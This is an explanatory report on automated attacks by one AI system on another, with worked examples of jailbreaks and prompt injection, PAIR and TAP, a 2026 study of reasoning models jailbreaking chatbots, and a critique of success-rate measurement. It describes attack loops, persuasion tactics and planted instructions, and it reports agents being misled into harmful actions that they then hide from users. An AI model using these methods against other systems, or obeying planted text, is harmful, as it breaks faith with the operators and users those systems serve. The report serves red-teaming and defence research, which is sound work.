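# Automated attacks by one AI system on another: the tools that exist and what full autonomy would need

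## What an automated attack by one AI on another consists of

In an automated attack by one AI system on another, software built on a language model tries to make a second such system do something the second system's owner does not want, without a person writing the individual messages. Most known examples come from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A few are attacks on live systems without the owner's permission.

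A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. Ordinary software called a harness turns it into an agent. The harness gives the model tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, keeps a record of what has happened, and calls the model again after each step until the task ends.

Suppose that an online shop runs such an agent as its assistant. The assistant answers customers, looks up stock and can change prices through a tool, and the shop's owner has told it to take orders about prices from her alone. Somebody now sets a second agent the task of getting a $30 mug listed for $1. The second agent is the attacker and the shop's assistant is the target, which some papers call the defender. (OpenAI has run a test much like this one, in which a model it had trained as an attacker got the agent in charge of an office vending machine to cut a price.)

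A third part, the judge, decides whether the attack worked. In the mug example, a few lines of code that look up the price are enough. When success depends on what the target wrote, the judge is usually another language model with grading instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried to misdirect agents by planting text in what the agents read. Most of the contest's 41 scenarios used both kinds of judge. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model graded from 0 to 10 how well the agent's final reply hid this from the user.

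### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and break-ins

People use "attacking an AI" for three different things, and the shop can suffer all of them.

In a jailbreak, a customer gets the assistant to give help that its developer has trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as part of a story. The customer is allowed to talk to the assistant, and only the request is forbidden. The attacker gets the forbidden answer, but the price of the mug stays at $30.

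A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms in *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's paper on its attacker model. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer or operator, whose instructions rank higher, for example by typing into the shop's chat window that the owner has approved a price of $1. An indirect injection is placed in material that the agent reads while doing its work, such as a product review or a supplier's email containing the same false claim, so the attacker doesn't need access to the chat.

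What an attacker can gain from a prompt injection depends on the target's tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. In his milder example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve it for interview.

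The third kind is an ordinary break-in to the computers and accounts around the model. The attacker guesses the owner's password, or finds a flaw in the shop's website, and edits the price table without involving the assistant. The attacker gains access to whatever the stolen account or compromised server can reach, which may be the whole customer database.

David C thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, though engineers can often fix other security flaws permanently. In SQL injection, for example, someone types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with queries that keep the user's input separate from the commands, so the database can never run the input. David C argues that language models have no such separation, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He therefore advises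 designers to limit what a misled agent can do.

The first two kinds are easy to mix up. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The difference matters for defence. One harmful action in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran was marking an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. No developer trains a model to refuse to mark emails as read, so training against dangerous requests gives little protection against this attack.

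One kind of attack can also enable another. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of an agent with command-line access to a simulated user's computer. A planted instruction told the agent to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An agent that complies lets the attacker run any code on that machine, and the attacker can then start a conventional cyberattack from there. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow this and the other new instructions it tried.

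### The basic loop

Nearly all automated attackers follow the same cycle. The attacker proposes a message, the harness sends it to the target, the attacker reads the reply, the judge scores the result, and the attacker revises the message and tries again. In the shop, the attacker might start by asking for a lower price. The assistant answers that only the owner can change prices, and the judge reports that the mug is still at $30. But the reply shows that the assistant treats the owner differently from customers, and the attacker can use that in its next message.

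This needs only black-box access, which means the attacker can send input and see output but can't see the model's internals. PAIR, a method from 2023, already worked this way, with one chatbot rewriting its jailbreaks after each refusal by another. The more elaborate harness that Wallace and colleagues built for OpenAI's attacker puts each draft in a fixed place in the target's task, such as a search result, and returns a record of everything the target did in response, along with comments from the judges.

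Revising an attack in response to earlier results makes it more effective. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker a fixed number of queries to a target and compared using them for separate fresh tries with using them for one continuous series, in which the attacker could learn from each result. The continuous series broke more of the test cases, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The attacker was a model with no special training in attacking, so the gain came from the harness.

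An attacker with a copy of the shop's assistant can run the loop against the copy and send the live system only the attack that worked.

### Five decisions

By the time the loop starts, somebody has already picked the shop and the mug. A whole attack contains at least five decisions:

1. Choosing the target: this shop, out of all the systems that might be open to attack.
2. Setting the goal: a $1 mug, a list of customers, or something else the target could deliver.
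3. Getting access: finding a chat window, an inbox or a review page whose text will reach the target.
4. Searching for an attack that works, which is the job of the loop.
5. Acting on success: buying the mug, telling the owner about the weakness, or using the new position for another attack.

This division is for comparing the cases in the sections below and does not come from the papers. Each case description includes whether a person or the AI made each decision.

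Published tests tend to settle most of the five in advance. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the organisers fixed the harmful action and the place where the planted text would go, and showed participants the conversation up to that point. Participants could choose among scenarios and anonymous models, but the contest measured the search. Dziemian and colleagues note that real attackers would see much less and would need separate reconnaissance to learn such details as the names of the agent's tools or the ID of the email in question. The contest's success rates are therefore an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted message, and are little guide to how often such attacks happen. If an AI attacker were tested under the same rules, even a perfect score would not show whether it could have found the target or a way in.

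### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that worked, and papers calculate it in two ways. The rate per attempt divides successful attempts by all attempts. Dziemian and colleagues use this method and report rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. At least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models in their contest. The rate per test case is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt worked. Wallace and colleagues used this rate to compare fresh attempts with revised ones.

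Counting successful attempts rather than scenarios with at least one success can greatly change how resistant a model looks. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that accompanies the model's release, gives both figures for Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the models' reasoning mode on and extra safeguards off, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, a more than twelvefold drop. But the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once fell by only a little under half, from 23 to 13. For an earlier test of its browser agent, Anthropic allowed the attacker 100 attempts per environment and published the percentage of attacks that succeeded, but not the number of environments in which at least one did.

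Comparing one attack's success rate over many tries with another's on a single try is misleading. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize a study that reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method got 392 replies to each harmful prompt and needed only one to succeed, while the older method got one reply per prompt. To show the effect of repetition alone, they sent 160 unaltered prompts to Llama 2, an old model from Meta, 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. In another group's comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model, although with a different judge.

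Judges also make mistakes, which do not cancel out. If a judge recognises a share *t* of real successes and wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes, a true success rate *a* is measured on average as *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two targets that both fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates can still be 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two. A small gap between two models may therefore come entirely from the judge's errors. The rates also vary between runs, and Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, recommend averaging over several runs.

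### What repeated tries add up to

Software can try again cheaply, so a low rate per attempt is weak comfort. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then all of *k* independent tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 4%, ten tries succeed at least once with probability about 34%, and fifty tries with about 87%.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects another. Measured results are well below what it predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that start close to the example's 4%, and these can be compared with the formula, as can the figures in the other sources.

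| Target | Success on one try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The main reason is that test cases differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has an 8% chance of success in half the scenarios and no chance in the other half. The average success rate is still 4%, but at least one of ten attempts now succeeds in 28% of scenarios, and at least one of fifty in 49%. No number of attempts will succeed in more than half. Similarly, all 200 attempts failed in 17 of the scenarios used to test Opus 4.8. In CAISI's tests, the agent followed some of the five test instructions far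 more often than others. Attempts can also resemble each other, so an attacker that keeps rewording a failed idea will keep failing for the same reason.

Revising the attack between tries has the opposite effect, since an attacker that learns from its failures is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first. The number of tries can also grow without the attacker repeating anything. Anthropic points out that one instruction planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so each new agent's visit is another attempt.

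Failed attacks on a live system leave traces, though. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and David C advises operators to log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the attack right. An attacker who can get a copy of the system avoids that risk by rehearsing on it.

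## What the viral demonstrations of chatbots talking to each other showed

Long before anyone built an automated attacker, people connected chatbots to each other to see what would happen. Four of these demonstrations became well known: a session between two programs in 1972, a video from Cornell University in 2011, a call between two voice agents in 2025, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. People made most of the arrangements in all four.

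### PARRY and DOCTOR

On 18 September 1972 two programs held a typed conversation over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. PARRY, built by the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, imitated a man with paranoid beliefs. DOCTOR, which the online encyclopedia EncycloReader classes with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist. PARRY ran at Stanford's AI laboratory and DOCTOR at the research company BBN, and the person running the session connected to both from a computer at UCLA. Cerf (1973) published the transcript in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR* to entertain the network's engineers.

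Neither program was a language model. DOCTOR mostly turned PARRY's last line into a question or asked PARRY to go on. PARRY had a stock of lines about horse racing, bookies and the Mafia, and said "I went to the races" six times. At the end of the session, PARRY said goodbye and DOCTOR billed it $399.29.

The transcript has somebody's jokes between the programs' lines, so at least one person was watching. It also contains an unattributed apology for an interruption. Cerf does not explain whether software passed each reply to the other program or somebody retyped it, so the session is weak evidence that two programs could talk without a person relaying their messages.

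### Two Cleverbots

In 2011 Hod Lipson, a Cornell engineering professor, asked two PhD students, Igor Labutov and Jason Yosinski, to prepare a demonstration for his artificial intelligence class. The students said in Boing Boing's *Short interview with creators of Cleverbot avatar video* (2011) that they had been working on robots that help people find things, and had wondered about one robot asking another for help. They first connected ELIZA to itself, but it soon began repeating itself. They then tried Cleverbot, a chatbot that anyone could use on the web.

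*Chatty robots go viral on YouTube* (Steele, 2011), Cornell's own account, describes how the students put two laptops side by side, connected both to Cleverbot, added computer-generated faces and voices, and started the conversation with "Hi". The two characters exchanged pleasantries, argued after one accused the other of being a robot, and moved on to religion. The students filmed part of the conversation and posted it on YouTube, where it had more than a million views by the end of August.

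Cleverbot's developer, Rollo Carpenter, designed it to draw on phrases from its past conversations, which had numbered more than 20 million since 1997. Steele suggests that one character said "I am a unicorn" because a human had presumably once typed it. The accusation of being a robot may well have the same origin, since it is an obvious thing to type to a chatbot. Lipson thought the conversation was less interesting than how people interpreted the video, with some seeing sexual tension between the characters.

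### GibberLink

In February 2025 a video of a call between two AI voice agents spread widely. One agent was trying to book a hotel for a wedding. After establishing that they were both AI, the agents switched from English to electronic beeps. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko had built the system, GibberLink, at a London programming event run by ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices.

The beeps came from ggwave, an existing open-source library that encodes text as sound, much as dial-up modems did in the 1980s, so the agents did not invent the signalling. In a list of answers reproduced in *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Starkov wrote that the agents "were explicitly prompted to switch to the protocol". The developers gave each agent a function to call once it had identified the other party as an AI and the other party had agreed to switch. The function ended the voice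 call and started ggwave, and the same language model carried on the conversation.

People had also set both agents' tasks. According to ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?*, the developers told one agent to get a room and the other, which played the hotel's booking system, to accommodate the request. They told neither agent that the other was an AI, but the caller announced during the call that it was one. The agents only had to recognise that the conditions held and call the function. The beeps weren't secret, since the devices displayed highlights of the conversation as text and anyone could decode the recording with ggwave's public web page.

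### Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where AI agents post and people are only supposed to read. Within days, agents had posted about their own consciousness, announced a religion based on crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

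Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that works on the owner's computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the owner installed Moltbook as an add-on and confirmed the agent by email and with a post on X. The add-on instructed the agent to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the checklist in it, which was to check the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Agents largely ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site made it a step in the checklist. When Moltbook redesigned the checklist in March, the number of posts per day halved.

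Owners also shaped their agents' behavior through files that set out their beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026). These files could even tell an agent to be independent. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran agents on Moltbook and gave one a file that began "You have FULL autonomy to act independently on Moltbook".

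### How much of Moltbook people wrote

Nobody has a reliable count of the posts that people wrote or prompted, partly because the degree of human involvement varied. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that some posts fell between human and AI text because an AI wrote them but a person had steered the topic.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, made the most detailed estimate of how many accounts were autonomous, using the timing of their posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it at odd moments makes the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced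 by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

These are shares of accounts, not of posts, and they leave out the 82% of accounts that had posted fewer than five times. The inference from timing is also shaky. An agent that posts four times in half an hour and then falls silent for two days scores well above 1, but its owner may have just switched the computer off. Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and relied instead on a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which every agent needed new login credentials. Li reports in one passage that human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that the scheduled agents resumed before the human operators did, and treats both as support for the method.

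Li's finding about the most famous posts is more limited. Li traced six viral themes, including consciousness, the crustacean religion and hostility to humans, to the first account that posted on each, and none of those accounts posted at clearly regular intervals. One theme, agents' talk of "my human", echoed wording in the site's instructions.

Some accounts were plainly automated. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines one called eudaemon_0, which produced 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly half followed the previous comment within five seconds, and some pairs of comments, each more than 500 characters long, arrived within thousandths of a second of each other, too fast for a person to have typed them. But timing cannot show who chose the subject, and the account mostly posted about trust between agents, a subject closely related to the security tool it was building for its user.

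People could also post directly. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to admit only AI, but 10a Labs points out that a person can get past it by giving the puzzle to a language model. 10a Labs also found two spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak. Ayan (2026) collected 2.19 million posts for *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* and concluded that there was no way to tell whether a given account was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one.

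### Moltbook's open database

The site also had an ordinary security hole. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found a database key in code that the website sent to every visitor. Such keys are often harmless because the database has rules that limit what each visitor can see. Moltbook had not set any, so anyone with the key could read and change everything.

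The database held 35,000 email addresses, the agents' private messages, and login tokens for 1.5 million registered agents. A stranger with the tokens could have posted as any of those agents. 404 Media also reported that anyone could take control of the site's agents. After Moltbook's first repair, the researchers could still edit other accounts' posts, and they changed one to prove it. Moltbook fixed the last flaw on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact.

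Wiz also found only about 17,000 owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per owner. That shows how easily someone could inflate the number of agents, but not how many posts people wrote. The flaw made an ordinary break-in possible.

### The demonstrations compared with an attack

The table sets the four cases against the five decisions in an attack.

| Decision | PARRY and DOCTOR | Cleverbots | GibberLink | Moltbook |
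|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the other party | People | People | People | Mostly the site's feed |
| Setting the goal | People: play a role | People: keep talking | People: book a room | Owners and the site's instructions |
| Getting access | People | People | People | Owners, through the add-on |
| Searching for an attack | None | None | None | None in the routine the site set |
| Acting on success | Nothing to act on | Nothing to act on | Continue the booking in sound | Tokens for some owners |

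Moltbook's agents had some choice about whom to answer, but they rarely sought anyone out. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents began when one commented on a new post in the feed.

In the first three demonstrations, neither side had a goal that the other was supposed to resist. GibberLink's caller was trying to book a room, and the booking agent had instructions to provide one. The developers could have made the call a test of an attack by giving the booking agent a minimum price and telling the caller to book for less, as with the $30 mug. They would then have needed a judge to check the booked price.

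Without such a goal, a chatbot has no failed attempt to learn from. DOCTOR kept deflecting, and PARRY kept talking about the races. An attacker in the basic loop would have changed its approach after the first deflection.

On Moltbook, the loop usually ended even earlier. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, so most never responded to the replies there. Upvotes provided some feedback, and *MoltNet* (2026) reports that agents posted more after one of their posts received many upvotes. But 97.3% of comments received none. Upvotes also measure popularity, so they could not have served as a judge.

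10a Labs classed 3,378 of 228,684 Moltbook posts (1.48%) as malicious, including attempts to collect passwords and to get other agents to run commands or install untrusted software. This figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed the posts. The company attributes the danger to people who exploit the trust built into many agents. Other researchers have searched the site for text that spreads itself from agent to agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found open conflict in only 0.01% of the relations between comments and the posts they answered.

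The money to be made was in token schemes, which did not require an agent to trick or defeat another. Ayan found that 62.8% of posts were entries in these schemes, most of them short lines of code that claimed a quantity of a digital token. An outside program read the posts and credited the tokens, which owners could then move to a cryptocurrency wallet. Only 8.2% of these posts received any comment.

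### A channel with no person in it

The demonstrations show that two AI systems can keep a conversation going while nobody writes, relays or approves the messages. The Cleverbots needed one word from a person to start. GibberLink's agents also switched from speech to non-speech sounds during the call and continued with the booking.

An attacker needs the same kind of channel, and in the first three demonstrations people had set it up between two systems they had chosen. Moltbook opened the channel to strangers, so an agent with access to its owner's files could read text from thousands of accounts that the owner had never checked. Some of the private messages that Wiz found between agents on Moltbook already contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

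## Reasoning models told to break other chatbots

In 2023, Chao, Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania connected two chatbots and told one to get particular content out of the other. They described the method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. Later work gave the attacker a more elaborate harness. A study published in February 2026 removed most of that harness to test whether a newer kind of model could succeed without it.

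### PAIR and its tree-search successor

In PAIR, people write the attacker's system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. The prompt names the forbidden answer and recommends one of three approaches (an appeal to logic, an appeal to authority or role-play), with examples. The two models then go through the basic loop, and after each failure the attacker writes a short assessment of what to improve. The attacker can see all its earlier attempts, but the target sees only the current message. PAIR can therefore only keep rewriting a single message and can't lead the target toward the answer over several turns.

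Chao and colleagues tried 100 harmful requests and allowed up to 90 messages for each, in 30 separate series of three. With the open model Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR got forbidden answers from Vicuna on 88% of the requests, from Gemini Pro on 73%, from GPT-4 on 48%, from Llama 2 on 4% and from Claude 2.1 on none. The successful attacks on GPT-4 took 24 messages on average. An older method, which searches for meaningless strings of characters, used about 256,000 queries per request and needed access to the target's internals.

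The judge in these tests was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. When Chao and colleagues compared it with the majority vote of three experts, it counted 7% of failures as successes and missed 47% of real successes. The rates for the weaker targets are therefore more likely too low than too high. Chao and colleagues preferred a judge that erred in this direction.

Two months later, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a branching search called TAP. The attacker writes several variants of each message, and a second model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The second model then scores the target's replies, and the attacker starts the next round from the highest-scoring messages. TAP broke GPT-4 on 90% of requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR in the same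 comparison. Against GPT-4 Turbo, removing the branching cut TAP's success rate from 84% to 48%. Removing the pruning lowered the success rate by at most 12 points but nearly doubled the number of queries.

### The 2026 experiment

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) replaced the branching and scoring with a reasoning model, which works through the problem in text hidden from the target before writing each message. The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen3 30B.

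Every attacker got the same system prompt, with one of 70 harmful goals inserted. The goals covered seven areas: violence, cybercrime, other crimes, drugs, self-harm, poison, and weapons and explosives. Grok 3 generated the goals and the researchers checked them by hand. Each conversation opened with "Hi!" and ran for ten turns. Unlike PAIR's targets, the targets here could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could start harmlessly and escalate. The attacker worked without supervision and had to judge its progress from the target's replies.

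This produced 2,520 conversations (4 × 9 × 70) and 25,200 replies from the targets. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 each scored the replies for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the three scores. A 5 required guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

### What the 97.14% counts

Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which they define as the share of items that reached the top score (68 of 70). An item therefore counts as broken if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets at any point in ten turns, which gives each item 360 chances.

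A typical attempt did much worse. Top scores made up 7.89% of replies in the cybercrime category, where they were most common, and 2.31% in the drugs category, where they were rarest. These shares understate how often an attacker succeeds over a whole conversation, because the attacker needs some turns to build up and may stop after succeeding. But if each of the 36 conversations about an item had the same independent chance of success, a 9.4% chance would be enough to reach 97%.

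The figure is easy to misread. The website Failure-First, for example, cites it as evidence that even well-aligned models are vulnerable to this kind of attack. But Claude 4 Sonnet, the most resistant target, gave a top-scoring reply on only two of the 70 items, so the attacks fully succeeded in at most eight of its 280 conversations. The overall figure would have been no lower if Claude had never given a top-scoring reply, provided that other targets gave one on those two items.

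### Results by attacker and target

The results for each attacker follow the same counting rule, with nine targets and 90 replies per item.

| Attacker | Items broken on at least one target | Average harm score | Refusals among 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

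DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on the most items, but Grok 3 Mini had the higher average because it kept asking for more detail after succeeding. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop, sometimes because it recognised the answer as harmful and refused to continue its own attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing further. Qwen3 235B frequently ignored its instructions and told the target what it was planning, and it sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak.

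DeepSeek-V3 was the weakest target, with top-scoring replies on 90% of items. The rate was 71.43% for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, and 61.43% for GPT-4o. o4-mini (34.29%) and Llama 3.1 70B (32.86%) were more resistant, and Claude 4 Sonnet (2.86%) was much more resistant than either. These figures are approximate because there were only 70 items. The preprint, *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), gives a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 72% for GPT-4o and 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude.

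The attackers mostly relied on ordinary persuasion. By a model's count, 84.75% of their messages used flattery or rapport-building, 68.56% presented the request as education or research, 65.67% presented it as hypothetical, and 44.42% used technical jargon. Most of these strategies were already in the system prompt, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond them.

### Whether reasoning made the difference

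Hagendorff and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they put the 70 requests to the targets directly. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring replies, on 4.28% of items, so the targets normally refused such requests or answered them harmlessly. But comparing this figure with 90% exaggerates the effect of the conversations, because each target gave 40 replies per item in the main experiment and apparently only one in the control. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who counts an item as broken after one success in many tries compare the result with that of repeating the plain request as many times.

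In the other control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, played the attacker with the same system prompt. Only four of 900 replies got the top score, and Hagendorff and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. The evidence for this is weaker than the four-in-900 figure suggests. With nine targets and ten turns, 900 replies cover only ten items, so DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on between one and four of them. Counted the same way as the headline figure, that is a success rate of 10% to 40%. Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, reached 12.86% on the full set of items and had a lower average harm score than DeepSeek-V3 (0.55 against 0.885).

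PAIR and TAP had also broken many models without using reasoning models as attackers. The 2026 experiment better supports a narrower claim, that some reasoning models can do with one prompt what earlier attackers did with a harness that generated, scored and selected messages for them.

As a defence, Hagendorff and colleagues added a fixed instruction to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if the conversation had asked for or escalated towards something harmful. DeepSeek-R1 then got only five top-scoring replies out of 900, and its average harm score fell from 1.84 to 0.86. By the same arithmetic as before, those five replies could have come from five different test items, which is half of the ten used. The researchers did not measure how often the instruction would make a model refuse harmless requests.

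### How far to trust the judges

The three judges agreed well on the general level of harm but only moderately on the exact score. Their average agreement beyond chance was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. As a check, the three researchers scored 100 randomly chosen replies, and their averages correlated closely with the judges' averages (0.925). But if 2% to 8% of all replies got a 5, the sample would contain only about two to eight of them. The check therefore tests whether the judges can tell harmless replies from harmful ones much better than it tests whether they gave 5s correctly.

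Other researchers have had worse results with model judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three chat models on replies that people had labelled. When these judges reported a success, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they found only 6% to 65% of the real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that many judges did little better than chance on replies to attacks, depending on the target, and that averaging several judges did not produce a clear match with human ratings.

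False successes affect the headline figure more than missed ones. A missed 5 changes nothing if another of the 360 replies on that item also scores 5, but a single false 5 makes the whole item count as broken. If judges wrongly gave a 5 to one in a hundred harmless replies at random, the success rate would be about 97% even if every attack failed. Real errors cluster on certain kinds of reply, and if the top score required an average of 5, all three judges had to make the same mistake. False 5s are therefore unlikely to explain the headline figure, but it is a poor measure of how often the attacks worked.

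Two of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, were also targets. Gemini was an attacker too, and Grok had generated the harmful goals. Chouldechova and colleagues mention evidence that models favour their own output when they act as judges, though it isn't obvious whether this would raise or lower a harm score. Hagendorff and colleagues verified the correctness of some harmful answers by hand but could not check them all, so confident, detailed instructions could have scored 5 even if they didn't work.

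### What people decided

The title calls the attackers autonomous, and they wrote every message of the attack without help. People chose the nine targets, connected the attackers to them, and approved the 70 goals, which a model had drafted. The attackers carried out the search, but with advice on how to handle refusals and which kinds of persuasion to try. Hagendorff and colleagues had refined that advice through extensive pretesting, and an attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The attackers did not have to use the answers they obtained, which went only into the researchers' records.

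The attackers also had no tools and no memory of other conversations, so an attacker that found a good approach to one target could not use it on the next. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that conversations of more than ten turns might raise the success rate, but longer conversations did not raise it in their tests.

### The alignment regression argument

Hagendorff and colleagues argue more broadly that a model that reasons better is also better at breaking other models. Each new generation could then undermine the safeguards of earlier, less capable models, and security could decline across all the models in use. They call this alignment regression, where alignment means training a model to behave as its developers intend, including refusing harmful requests. Some researchers instead expect alignment to get easier as models become more capable.

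Their experiment supports only part of this argument. All four attackers come from about the same period, so the results can't show a trend across generations. Newer or more capable targets didn't consistently resist better, either. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, resisted much better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, and Claude 4 Sonnet resisted attackers of its own generation almost completely. This suggests that developers' choices in safety training matter a great deal. The argument also requires comparing how fast attackers and targets improve, because better attackers reduce overall security only if targets improve more slowly or old targets stay in use.

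Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the capabilities of both the attacker and the target. They ran PAIR, TAP and two other methods on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Models with safety training often refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers first trained their attackers further to stop them refusing. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. More capable attackers broke more targets on average, as the regression argument predicts. But more capable targets were harder to break, and success fell steeply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

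Panfilov and colleagues describe this with the gap *g* between the two models:

*g* = logit(attacker's test score) − logit(target's test score), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)).

Their median curve for the success rate *s* is then

logit(*s*) = 1.73*g* − 0.79.

If the two models are equally capable, *g* is 0 and the curve gives a success rate of about 31%. If the attacker scores 73% and the target 50%, *g* is about 1 and the rate rises to 72%. With the scores reversed, the rate falls to 7%. A request counts as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked.

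This curve supports the more modest half of the regression argument, that a new attacker threatens last year's models. But if attackers and targets improve at the same pace, the success rate of attacks between models of the same generation does not change. Older models remain a problem for as long as people use them, and a shop that never updates its assistant would face stronger attackers every year. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

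Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their test scores would suggest, possibly because of heavier safety training. Later Llama models lost this advantage. This is also a regression, but it came from changes in the defending models.

Neither study gives a success rate for the models in use in late 2026, since the newest targets in both date from the first half of 2025. Both studies tested only chat without tools. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests, Claude Opus 5 resisted the automated attacker Shade better than Opus 4.8 did, which fits the idea that targets improve too. Those attacks were prompt injections against a coding agent, so they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

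The curve could also miss a jump in attacking ability. Panfilov and colleagues used general-purpose models as attackers and warn that scores on a test of academic knowledge may not predict much about a model trained specifically to attack. They add that the trained attackers available at the time often did poorly against newer targets.

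## GPT-Red, the attacker OpenAI trained against its own models

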